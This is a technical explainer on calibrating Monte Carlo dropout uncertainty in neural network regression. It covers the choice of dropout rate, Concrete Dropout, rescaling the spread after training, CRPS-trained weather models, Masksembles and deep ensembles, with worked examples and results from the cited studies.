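Gal's experiments in *Deep Insights* show how a wrong noise term distorts the choice of rate. He trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, fixing the precision τ in advance, and scored them by held-out log-likelihood. This is the average log of the probability density that the forecast gives to the observed values, and higher is better. At τ = 50, a noise standard deviation of 0.14, networks without dropout could not cover the scatter in the data. Raising the rate helped until the network began to underfit at 0.75. At τ = 10, a noise standard deviation of 0.32, the network without dropout fitted well and a rate of 0.5 made the score worse. All the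 scores he plotted for τ = 10 were higher than those for τ = 50, so correcting the noise term helped more than any change of rate.

### How many runs are enough

The weights and the dropout rate determine the spread of the predictions at each input, so more forward passes give a more precise estimate of that spread but do not make it wider.

The number of runs needed depends on what the user wants to estimate. For a single reported interval, the sampling error of the spread is about 10 per cent with 50 runs and 2 per cent with 1,000. These errors largely average out when the user compares dropout rates over a thousand validation cases, so 25 to 50 runs per case are usually enough. Estimating the mean takes even fewer. If the spread is 0.4 times the error, using ten runs raises the RMSE by less than 1 per cent. Reading an interval directly from the sorted members takes the most runs, because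 only two or three members in a hundred lie below the 2.5 per cent point.

Luna and colleagues compared 25, 100 and 1,000 runs. The error was lowest at the same moderate dropout rates in all three cases. More runs improved the coverage somewhat, especially at rates of 0.4 to 0.6, and increased the average spread only slightly. A user can check whether the number of runs is enough by doubling it and seeing whether the coverage changes.

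In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) studied a network that diagnoses brain tumours from scans. They examined the number of runs separately from calibration, and found that calibration was best at moderate dropout rates. Their tasks were classification and outlining, so the result does not identify a good rate for regression.

### The search in Gal and Ghahramani's regression tests

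Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout on ten regression data sets from the public UCI repository, including house prices, concrete strength and yacht resistance. They tried only two dropout rates, 0.05 and 0.005, because the data sets were fairly small and the networks typically had just 50 hidden units. They chose the precision τ to maximise the validation log-likelihood, using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

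At a dropout rate of 0.005, about 78 per cent of masks leave all 50 hidden units on. At 0.05, a mask typically drops two or three. Dropout still had some effect on the Boston house-price data, where setting the rate to zero raised the RMSE from 2.97 to 3.07 and lowered the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59.

Good log-likelihoods in these tests are weak evidence about the quality of the spread across masks. A normal distribution with a constant standard deviation equal to the RMSE has an average log-likelihood of −1.42 − log(RMSE). For concrete strength, where the RMSE is 5.23, this gives −3.07, compared with −3.04 for dropout. The difference is less than 0.07 on all eight data sets whose published errors have enough digits for the comparison. A well-chosen constant noise term could therefore account for nearly all of dropout's log-likelihood performance.

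The original search also leaked information. It used the same tuned settings for every random split of a data set, so some points used to choose the settings later served as test points. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) ran a cleaner search in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, setting aside a fifth of each training set for validation. They tried a grid of pairs of τ and dropout rate, and trained for 4,000 passes through the data. The table compares the original results with those from longer training alone and from longer training plus the grid search.

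| Data set | RMSE, original | RMSE, longer training | RMSE, with grid search | Log-likelihood, original | Log-likelihood, longer training | Log-likelihood, with grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.90 | −2.46 | −2.40 | −2.40 |
| Concrete strength | 5.23 | 4.93 | 4.82 | −3.04 | −2.97 | −2.93 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 | −1.99 | −1.72 | −1.21 |
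| Power plant | 4.02 | 4.00 | 4.01 | −2.80 | −2.79 | −2.80 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | −1.55 | −1.38 | −1.25 |

Most of the improvement on the yacht data came from longer training. If a sweep stops training early, a dropout rate can therefore look bad only because the network hasn't finished training. The grid search halved the error on the energy data, but it changed τ, and therefore the weight decay, as well as the dropout rate, so the gain cannot be attributed to the rate alone.

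The energy result also shows why log-likelihood should be reported with coverage or a spread-error ratio. The log-likelihood indicates that the predictive distribution's width was probably wrong, but not whether it was too wide or too narrow. With an RMSE of 0.54, a normal distribution of constant width scores about −1.21 whether its standard deviation is 1.2, more than twice the error, or 0.32, well below it.

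Later searches target calibration directly. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) searched over settings such as the dropout rate and the number of hidden units, using a loss that includes the uncertainty. On a simple classification problem, this cut the calibration error from 7.2 per cent to between 3.4 and 3.7 per cent. On a noisier version, where the error started at 9.5 per cent, one search algorithm cut it to 4.5 per cent and another only to 8.2 per cent.

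A grid search becomes impractical when each layer has its own rate. Four candidate rates make 64 combinations in three layers and about a quadrillion in 25.

### Learning the rate during training

Gal and colleagues designed Concrete Dropout to avoid this search by learning each layer's dropout rate during training, along with the weights. Training adjusts both by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each value would affect the loss and then moves that value in the direction that lowers the loss.

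An ordinary mask blocks this calculation. For each unit, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and drops the unit if u is greater than 1 − p. A tiny change in p almost never changes which units fall on the wrong side of that line, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Concrete Dropout replaces the yes-or-no decision with a degree of dropping, z, between 0 and 1:

$$z=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac1t\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right),\qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} .$$

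The layer multiplies the unit's value by 1 − z and divides by 1 − p as usual. The temperature t, set to 0.1 in the published code, controls how close z stays to 0 or 1. At p = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z of almost exactly 0, so the unit stays on. A draw of 0.95 gives 0.999, so the unit is almost completely off. A draw of 0.91 gives 0.76, but only about 8 per cent of draws give a z between 0.01 and 0.99.

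For a fixed u, the degree of dropping now changes smoothly with p:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial p}=\frac{z(1-z)}{t\,p(1-p)} .$$

Training multiplies this derivative by the effect of z on the loss and sums the results over the units to get the gradient for p. The software adjusts log(p/(1 − p)) rather than p itself, which keeps p between 0 and 1.

The loss also needs a reason to keep the rate above zero, because the data term usually penalises spread. Gal and colleagues take that reason from the Bayesian objective. For N training examples, they minimise

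$$\text{average negative log-likelihood}+\frac1N\sum_{\text{layers}}\Big[\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2-K\,H(p)\Big],$$

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

K is the number of units the layer's mask can drop, and H(p) is the entropy of the mask, a measure of its randomness. The entropy is zero at p = 0 and highest at p = 0.5, so the last term pushes the rate towards 0.5. When the rate is fixed, this term is constant, so ordinary dropout training can omit it.

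The entropy term shrinks as N grows, but the average cost of the spread does not, so the best rate falls. The one-layer network that estimates a constant Y makes this concrete. Its squared spread is about Y²p/((1 − p)K), and with noise variance σ² it adds half of that divided by σ² to the average loss. The weight penalty is negligible in this example. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

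$$(1-p)^2\log\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{NY^2}{2K^2\sigma^2} .$$

The right-hand side grows with N, and the left-hand side grows only if p falls. The table gives solutions to the equation for 500 units, a mean of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 1.

| Readings | Learned rate | Spread at that rate | Correct uncertainty of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.056 |
| 3,200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
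| 32,000 | 0.0016 | 0.018 | 0.0056 |

The rate moves in the right direction, but the spread is between 3 and 14 times too wide. Learning the rate minimises this objective but doesn't guarantee calibration, so a learned rate must still pass the same validation as one chosen by hand.

In a simulation, Gal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on data from y = 2x + 8 with a noise standard deviation of 1. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten examples, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the data grew, the spread shrank and the learned noise approached its true value.

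Tests from 2017, now mainly of historical interest, compared learned dropout rates with rates chosen by hand on nine UCI data sets. The learned rates gave a lower RMSE on five data sets, a higher one on three and the same on one. They gave a better log-likelihood on four and a worse one on five. The learned rate for the input layer fell almost to zero on all nine, which agrees with the usual advice to drop few inputs or none.

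The noise term again mattered more than the rate. On the wine data, a final refit of τ raised the log-likelihood from −1.70 to −0.94 and left the RMSE at 0.62. Dropout with a hand-chosen rate had a log-likelihood of −0.90.

Users who copy the published code need to set the strength of the entropy term. For squared-error loss with N examples, it should be 2/(τN), but the default is 0.00001, which is right for 200,000 examples at τ = 1. With 1,000 examples at the same τ, the default is 200 times too weak and lets the dropout rates fall too far.

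An R version of the code from Posit, a software company, has the same default, although its worked examples set the value correctly. To compute the final band, it adds the standard deviations of the model uncertainty and the noise. For independent sources, it should add the variances, so two standard deviations of 1.0 would give a total of 1.41, not 2.0. The example also averages the logarithms of the members' noise variances before converting back, which gives a smaller figure than averaging the variances.

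### Learned rates in a crash simulation

Chavare's crash study is the main recent example of learned dropout rates producing a band that is not too narrow. All 25 of the network's dropout layers started at a rate of 0.10. Layers that take in the beam's shape ended between 0.119 and 0.143, and the others between 0.078 and 0.090. The table compares the dropout band with the band from the ten separately trained networks in each of the five test runs. Both bands describe the movement of one point on the beam and extend two standard deviations on either side of the mean.

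| Test run | Dropout coverage (%) | Dropout band width (mm) | Deep ensemble coverage (%) | Deep ensemble band width (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 12.6 | 67 | 11.1 |
| 16 | 100 | 14.5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 33 | 100 | 14.1 | 67 | 11.1 |
| 37 | 100 | 14.3 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 83 | 100 | 15.3 | 65 | 10.0 |
| Average | 100 | 14.2 | 42.2 | 7.7 |

Chavare obtained these results with dropout rates near 0.1 and no noise term. They contradict the claim that Monte Carlo dropout is always overconfident. The 95 per cent band had full coverage, so it may even have been too wide.

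The calibration came with a loss of accuracy. The dropout network's error over the whole beam was 4.50 per cent with the masks off. The ensemble's 2.89 per cent is the average of its ten members' separate errors, including 6.69 per cent for one badly trained member. The other nine had errors of about 2.5 per cent, little more than half the dropout network's error.

Five test runs cannot establish the coverage for new designs. Because the time steps within a run are closely related, the evidence amounts to five successes in five trials. If only 55 per cent of new runs were fully covered, all five test runs would still be covered about one time in twenty. The coverage figure also comes from one point out of 13,882 and one trained dropout network, so it does not show whether the bands are right elsewhere on the beam or whether another random start would give the same result.

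Chavare describes the estimates as free of hyperparameters (settings the user has to choose), but he chose one himself by fixing the weight of the entropy term at 0.001. A larger weight favours higher dropout rates, which usually widen the band. In Gal and colleagues' objective, a factor of 1/N weakens the entropy term as training simulations are added. Chavare's formula lacks this factor, so adding simulations does not weaken the term. Someone adopting his method would need validation runs to choose the weight and separate test runs to check the coverage.

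### Rescaling the spread after training

If the spread is too small by a similar factor at most inputs, the user can multiply it by a constant k and leave the network alone. For normal errors, the factor that gives the validation data the highest likelihood is

$$k=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-m_i)^2}{s_i^2}} .$$

Suppose five temperature forecasts in the validation set have spreads of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 degrees and errors of 0.6, 0.3, 1.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The errors are 3, 1, 3, 2 and 2 times the spreads. The squares of these ratios average 5.4, so k is 2.32. A new forecast with a spread of 0.28 degrees then has a standard deviation of 0.65.

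One unusual case can distort this calculation. If a sixth forecast has a spread of 0.05 and an error of 0.5, ten times the spread, k doubles to 4.6 and the bands for the other five forecasts become much too wide. The remedy is to use a larger validation set and check the coverage after rescaling.

Rescaling leaves the mean prediction, and therefore the error, unchanged, whereas raising the dropout rate usually changes both. If dropout acts only before a linear output layer, raising the rate at prediction time from 0.1 to about 0.38 widens the spread 2.3 times. This gives the same bands as multiplying the spread by 2.3, apart from sampling error, so the extra dropout has no advantage over rescaling. In deeper networks, the higher rate can also shift the mean. A user who intends to rescale can therefore choose the rate for accuracy and for how well the spread separates large errors from small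 ones.

A multiplier is a poor substitute for a noise term when the noise is about the same everywhere. Where the spread s is very small, multiplying it still leaves it small, even though every new observation carries the full noise. The user can instead fit a variance of k²s² + σ² on the validation set, where k corrects the model uncertainty and σ² adds the noise. Neither the multiplier nor this fit corrects an uncertainty band that has the wrong shape.

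### Dropout injection

Rescaling also allows dropout on a network trained without it. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, add dropout layers to the trained network and fit the dropout rate and scale factor together on validation data. Such networks stay accurate only at low rates, which give a spread much smaller than the errors. The scale factor widens the spread to a useful size without raising the rate.

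The fitting needs no more work than an ordinary sweep of rates. At each candidate rate, the formula above gives the best k directly. Substituting it into the negative log-likelihood leaves, apart from a constant,

$$\log k(p)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log s_i(p),$$

and the user picks the rate that makes this smallest. Choosing the rate first and rescaling afterwards can give a worse result, because without k the search rejects low rates merely for having a small spread.

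Ledda and colleagues compared injected dropout with dropout used in training on eight UCI data sets, at 15 rates from 0.001 to 0.5. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. The lowest rates gave very poor likelihoods without rescaling, but with rescaling the likelihood stayed fairly steady down to a rate of 0.001. Injected dropout was also more accurate on average, but they attribute this to the small networks, which underfitted when trained with dropout. The advantage may not carry over to large networks.

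They also tested larger convolutional networks that count people in camera images. The error increased exponentially over the range of dropout rates used on the UCI data, so they used only rates from 0.001 to 0.01. Even with the best scale factor for the likelihood, most of the networks were badly calibrated, with a miscalibration area above 0.3 (the worst possible is 0.5). A few cases with very small spreads may have inflated the factor, as in the temperature example.

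They adjusted k until the observed coverage matched the stated coverage on average over many interval widths. This greatly improved the calibration but slightly reduced the likelihood. The user therefore has to decide whether coverage or likelihood matters more, and for someone who reports intervals it is normally coverage.

A later method, *Rate-In* (2025), adapts the dropout rates at prediction time and was tested on medical images. For a regression model, Ledda and colleagues' simpler version is easier to check because it has only one dropout rate and one factor.

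### Widening the network so that it tolerates a higher rate

A wider layer has more units left after each mask, so the network can often stay accurate at a higher dropout rate. *Deep Insights* recommends large networks partly for this reason. The Bayesian objective also favours higher rates in large networks, because it multiplies the entropy term by the number of units. In Gal and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the learned rates rose with network size in every layer except the first.

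But widening also reduces the spread. Suppose the user widens a layer just enough to keep the average number of surviving units, n = K(1 − p), constant. The formula for a wide layer with a fixed output then becomes

$$s\approx Y\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} .$$

A layer of 128 units at a rate of 0.1 keeps about 115. To keep 115 at a rate of 0.5, it needs 230 units. The spread is then 2.2 times its value at 0.1, compared with 3 times if the layer stays at 128 units. The number of weights between two such layers more than triples. In a layer widened this way, the spread never exceeds 3.2 times its value at 0.1, however high the rate.

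Keeping the same number of surviving units does not guarantee the same accuracy, because the set of other units active alongside each one now varies much more. Testing the wider network at both the old and new rates helps separate the effect of width from that of extra dropout. If the wider network is already more accurate or better calibrated than the original at the old rate, that improvement comes from the width.

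## Getting more spread without a higher dropout rate

A user can widen the spread at a fixed dropout rate by changing the loss or by making the ensemble members less alike. Squared error penalises any difference between predictions made with different masks, so the user can replace it with a loss that rewards differences of the right size. To make the members less alike, the user can drop larger pieces of the network, use a small fixed set of masks or train several networks separately. Changing the loss has produced better recent results in regression, although those results come from weather forecasting.

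### A training loss that rewards spread

The loss is the CRPS, which the software computes from a handful of members at each training step. With M members ŷ₁ to ŷ_M and a target y, the "fair" version is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}|\hat y_m-y|\;-\;\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m\neq n}|\hat y_m-\hat y_n| .$$

The first term is the average absolute error of the members. The second is half the average distance between two different members. It is subtracted, so greater distance improves the score.

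With two members, the loss is zero if the target lies between the two predictions. Otherwise it is the distance from the target to the nearer prediction. In the table, the target is 22.0 degrees and every pair of predictions has a mean of 21.0.

| Two members | Fair CRPS | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 21.0 and 21.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 20.8 and 21.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| 20.0 and 22.0 | 0 | 2.00 |
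| 19.0 and 23.0 | 0 | 5.00 |

When two members are both wrong, their squared error is lowest if they agree, but the fair CRPS falls as they move apart, until one of them reaches the target.

On this single target, the members could go on moving apart at no cost. But masks are random, so training cannot send one member above every target and the other below it. As the spread grows, both members more often land far out on the same side. Suppose the members are normally distributed around the ensemble mean with spread s, and the targets around the same mean with standard deviation σ. The expected loss is then

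$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left(\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

which is lowest at s = σ, a spread-error ratio of 1. For σ = 1, the loss is 0.80 with no spread, 0.63 at a spread of 0.4, 0.56 at 1 and 0.66 at 2. A member's expected squared error rises throughout, from 1 to 1.16, 2 and 5.

A common alternative to the fair version divides the second sum by 2M² instead of 2M(M − 1), which makes a significant difference when M is small. With two members, it halves the reward for spread and the loss is lowest at s = 0.38σ, so training on it would produce an overconfident network.

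The weights can increase the spread without a change in the dropout rate, because large contributions that partly cancel give a wider spread than equal contributions with the same sum. Suppose the last hidden layer has 500 units, the output is 10 and the dropout rate is 0.1. Equal contributions give a spread of 0.15, while contributions of 0.153 from half the units and −0.113 from the rest give a spread of 1.0. Training with the fair CRPS preserves these larger contributions if the errors are about 1.0.

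The spread now covers all the error of the ensemble mean, including noise, so adding a separate noise term would count the noise twice. More data will not shrink the spread below the noise level.

The loss also matches the spread to errors on the training data. An overfitted network has smaller errors there than on new data, so it can still be overconfident. The loss does not constrain the spread where there are no training inputs, and with one hidden layer, the spread still cannot peak in a gap between them.

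### Three weather models trained this way

In *U-Cast*, Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) argue that losses such as squared error, not dropout itself, caused the narrow spread in earlier weather studies. Their model, also called U-Cast, is a standard convolutional network with 895 million weights that forecasts in 12-hour steps on a 1.5-degree grid (about 170 km at the equator). In *Otter Weather*, Diaconu, Markou and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a transformer that forecasts in 6-hour steps.

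*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) builds on Aardvark, a published model that forecasts directly from raw observations. Aardvark's encoder turns the observations into a map of the current weather, its processor moves that map forward a day at a time, and its decoder produces forecasts for individual weather stations. Almeida and colleagues added learned random noise to the encoder and dropout to the processor.

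| | U-Cast | Otter | Aardvark with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05, processor only |
| Training before the CRPS | 100 passes through the data on absolute error | 20 passes on RMSE | Published weights |
| CRPS training | 8 passes, two members | 5 passes with two members, then one pass on forecasts of up to three days | One forecast day after another with seven members, then jointly with the encoder |
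| Spread-error ratio | Above 0.85 for nearly all variables and lead times, with four fine-tuned copies | 0.94 on average over ten days, with three fine-tuned copies | 0.97 at day 1, falling to 0.92 at day 10, from dropout alone |

The 2022 weather network discussed earlier had a ratio of 0.40 for geopotential with dropout at 0.1. A single copy of U-Cast was still overconfident, mainly in forecasts of one to seven days, but Rühling Cachay and colleagues describe the shortfall as slight. They attribute it to the weights that all masks share, which keep the members correlated.

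For Aardvark, the ratio of the whole ensemble, including encoder noise, fell from 1.03 at day 1 to 0.93 at day 10. Its rank histograms were close to flat. At day 1, the two outermost positions held between 3.1 and 5.5 per cent of observations, depending on the variable, compared with 4 per cent for a calibrated ensemble.

The added spread did not reduce accuracy. On average, the mean of the new Aardvark ensemble had an RMSE 11 per cent lower than that of the original single forecast. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to averaging over members, though the additional training may have helped too.

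### Dropout compared with injected noise

Most earlier weather models trained on the CRPS get their variation from injected noise. The software draws random numbers for each member and uses them to rescale and shift the values inside the network. U-Cast and Otter both had a better CRPS with dropout, but a ratio closer to 1 with injected noise. In U-Cast, injected noise made the CRPS significantly worse for forecasts of one to seven days.

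These comparisons probably favour dropout. Both networks had already trained with dropout masks before the CRPS stage, whereas the noise layers were new and had only a few passes through the data to learn. The noise version was also sensitive to its settings. In Otter, changing one learning rate (the size of the training steps) raised its ratio from 0.932 to 0.957 and barely worsened CRPS.

Training settings also affected the dropout versions. Diaconu and colleagues found that Muon, a recent training algorithm, gave a better CRPS than the more common AdamW but a narrower spread. Training on the CRPS from the start, with the same total computing budget, gave a ratio closer to 1 than fine-tuning did, with almost the same CRPS. U-Cast did worse when trained this way, with a CRPS of 0.225 instead of 0.218 for temperature 12 hours ahead.

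### What changed besides the loss

U-Cast and Otter differ from the 2022 network in much more than their loss. They have finer grids, more input variables and far larger networks. U-Cast's CRPS for geopotential at three days was 55 m²/s², about a third of the 156 that the 2022 network reached with dropout, so U-Cast needed much less spread to match its error. Both models also build a three-day forecast from many short steps, which lets small differences between members grow, whereas the 2022 network made the forecast in one step.

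Comparing the spread of the same network, at the same dropout rate, when trained on squared error and when trained on the CRPS would isolate the effect of the loss. None of the three studies reports this comparison, but two of their experiments come close by changing one thing at a time.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues repeated U-Cast's CRPS stage at dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.15. With fixed weights, the square-root formula predicts 1.8 times as much spread at the higher rate. But the lowest rate gave the spread-to-error ratio closest to 1, and the CRPS stayed within 1 per cent of its value at 0.10. Training must have adjusted the weights enough to cancel the effect of the rate.

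The other experiment kept the Aardvark dropout rate at 0.05 and changed only the training. When Almeida and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder and processor separately, the ensemble's ratio at day 1 was 1.22, meaning the spread was too wide. Training them jointly lowered the ratio to 1.03. For wind speed at weather stations, joint training that included the decoder raised the ratio from 0.32–0.41 to 0.74–0.90. Training can therefore raise or lower the spread substantially without changing the dropout rate.

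In another control, Almeida and colleagues fine-tuned the processor on starting maps without noise. Its dropout spread at day 1 was smaller, and the encoder's share of the total variance rose from 14 to 25 per cent. In the main version, the dropout spread had evidently come to cover part of the uncertainty in the starting map. They interpret the dropout variance as approximately model uncertainty but call it an upper bound. In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, each member is one fixed function, but Almeida and colleagues draw new masks at each daily step, so the masks act as random disturbances that accumulate over the forecast.

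The dropout rate still affects accuracy. In Otter's first training stage, removing dropout raised the RMSE at 24 hours by about 18 per cent. Doubling both the dropout rate (to 0.2) and the rate at which training skips whole blocks of layers raised it by only 0.5 per cent. With a CRPS loss, a user can choose the dropout rate mainly for accuracy and let training set the spread.

### Dropping larger pieces of the network

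A convolutional network stores an image or map as grids of values, and neighbouring values are often similar. If a mask removes one value, the next layer can recover most of its information from the neighbours, so the members make nearly the same prediction. Structured dropout instead removes related units together. *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* (Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu, 2019) compares three versions, which drop small patches of a grid, whole grids (called channels) or whole blocks of layers.

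If every unit in a layer contributes equally, dropping units in groups of g multiplies the spread by √g at the same dropout rate. In the one-layer network with 500 weights, dropping groups of ten at a rate of 0.1 makes the layer behave like one with 50 separate units. This gives about the same spread and shortfall of the mean as dropping single units at a rate of 0.5, so grouping offers no better trade-off than a higher rate. Any advantage in a real network has to come from what the network learns when whole features are dropped during training.

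Zhang and colleagues found such an advantage in image classification. They measured how much the members agree on which images they classify correctly. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and lower scores mean the members differ more. The table shows this score at a dropout rate of 0.1. The calibration error and accuracy are for CIFAR-100, the hardest of their three image datasets, with each method at its best dropout rate.

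| Method | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 0.696 | 0.790 | 9.3 | 74.7 |
| Patches | 0.568 | 0.708 | 5.5 | 75.4 |
| Channels | 0.615 | 0.690 | 3.6 | 75.4 |
| Blocks of layers | 0.512 | 0.720 | 3.1 | 76.2 |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 0.586 | 0.660 | 5.0 | 78.4 |

Dropping channels or blocks cut the calibration error to about a third of ordinary dropout's, with slightly higher accuracy. Raising the rate of ordinary dropout also improved calibration on the CIFAR images, but accuracy fell significantly. The best structure varied, and on street-number photographs, which Zhang and colleagues classified with a shallower network, dropping blocks gave members that agreed with each other slightly more than those of ordinary dropout.

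The experiments did not include regression. More varied ensemble members should also widen the spread of regression predictions, but whether that spread matches the errors depends on the task. A network without a convolutional or similar structure may also have no natural groups of units to drop.

### A small fixed set of masks

Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that dropout members are similar because the masks change throughout training. Every unit has to work with every possible combination of other units, which pushes all the members towards the same predictions. Their method, Masksembles, fixes a few masks before training. Each training example goes through one of these masks, and at prediction time the network runs once with each.

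The user chooses three numbers: the number of masks N, the number of active units in each mask M, and a scale S. The software then:

1. Creates N masks with M × S positions each.
2. Switches on M positions at random in each mask.
3. Removes any position that is off in every mask.

The overlap between two masks is the number of units active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. On average it is about

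$$\frac{1}{2S-1},$$

which is 1 at S = 1, a third at S = 2 and a fifth at S = 3. With many masks, the method becomes ordinary dropout at a rate of 1 − 1/S. With almost no overlap, it approaches a set of separate networks.

Ordinary dropout at the matching rate has the same average overlap between masks as Masksembles. For example, at a rate of 0.5, two random masks share on average a third of the units that either uses, which is the overlap in Masksembles at S = 2. Masksembles differs by reusing the same few masks throughout training, so the units in each mask can adapt to one another. The user can also raise S while holding M constant, which reduces the overlap without leaving each member fewer units.

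This needs a wider layer, but fewer units than separate networks would need in total. With four masks of 100 active units and S = 2, the layer has about 188 units after step 3, compared with 400 across four separate networks. The drawback is that the user must fix the number of members before training. Ordinary dropout can be run more times to estimate the spread more precisely, but a network with four masks gives only four predictions.

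Durasov and colleagues report that Masksembles matched deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a fraction of the computing resources. These are again classification tests, so anyone using Masksembles for regression would need to check the spread-error ratio.

### Training several networks separately

The members of a deep ensemble share no weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) sets out the standard recipe, which uses five networks by default. Each network is trained on the whole training set in a different order and outputs a mean and a noise variance. The user combines these in the same way as for a dropout network with two outputs. Training each network on a different random sample of the data gave worse results, since such a sample contains only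 about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

They reported that deep ensembles matched or clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout across their classification and regression benchmarks. The regression result is now mainly of historical interest as a comparison of spread. Their networks learned a noise variance for each input, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's dropout networks used one constant for a whole data set, so the noise term alone could explain a better likelihood. Longer training also later improved the published dropout scores.

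They ran a small test on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise, comparing the full method with the spread of networks trained on squared error alone, which have no noise term. The spread alone was the poorer measure of uncertainty. A deep ensemble without a noise term leaves out the same part of the forecast as dropout without one.

Ensemble members differ more than dropout members because each is trained from its own random start, and many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's summary of *Deep Ensembles* (Fort et al., 2019), networks from different random starts end in separate low-error regions, with high-error barriers between them. Dropout members, by contrast, all come from a single trained set of weights.

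Networks whose weights are far apart don't necessarily make different predictions, since swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. The variation is useful when the networks agree near the data, where training constrains them, and disagree elsewhere. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled networks from several starts, the uncertainty band widened away from the data.

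Nothing guarantees it, however: the deep ensemble in the crash study was overconfident because nine of its ten networks shared the same error.

U-Cast and Otter save compute by having the copies share their early training and separate only during fine-tuning. Otter's ratio was 0.94 both for three copies fine-tuned with different learning rates and for copies with different random seeds. Compared with the European weather centre's ensemble, the combined CRPS was 6.1 per cent better when the copies had different learning rates and 6.4 per cent better when they had different seeds, while single copies were between 4.5 and 4.7 per cent better. A larger version of Otter reached a ratio of 0.95.

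### Training and prediction costs

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout with a CRPS loss | At least two runs per example in the CRPS stage | One network | One per member |
| Structured dropout | About the same as ordinary dropout, or less when it skips layers | One network | One per member |
| Masksembles | One network, usually wider | One wider network | One per mask |
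| Copies from shared early training | One early stage plus one fine-tuning per copy | One network per copy | One per member |
| Deep ensemble of five | Five full trainings | Five networks | Five |

The CRPS stage can be a small part of the total training time. U-Cast's first stage took 7 days on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor, and its CRPS stage took 1.2 days. Four fine-tuned copies took 11.8 days, including the shared first stage, compared with about 33 days for four complete trainings. Someone who already has a network trained on absolute or squared error would need to run only the fine-tuning.

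Deep ensembles take the most computation to train and the most storage, but they can take less computation than dropout to make a prediction. An ensemble of five networks needs five runs per prediction, whereas a dropout network the size of one member needs 25 to 50 for a reasonably precise spread. If dropout acts only near the output, though, the software can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last ones, which removes most of that difference. With only five members, the estimated spread for any single input has a sampling error of about 35 per cent.
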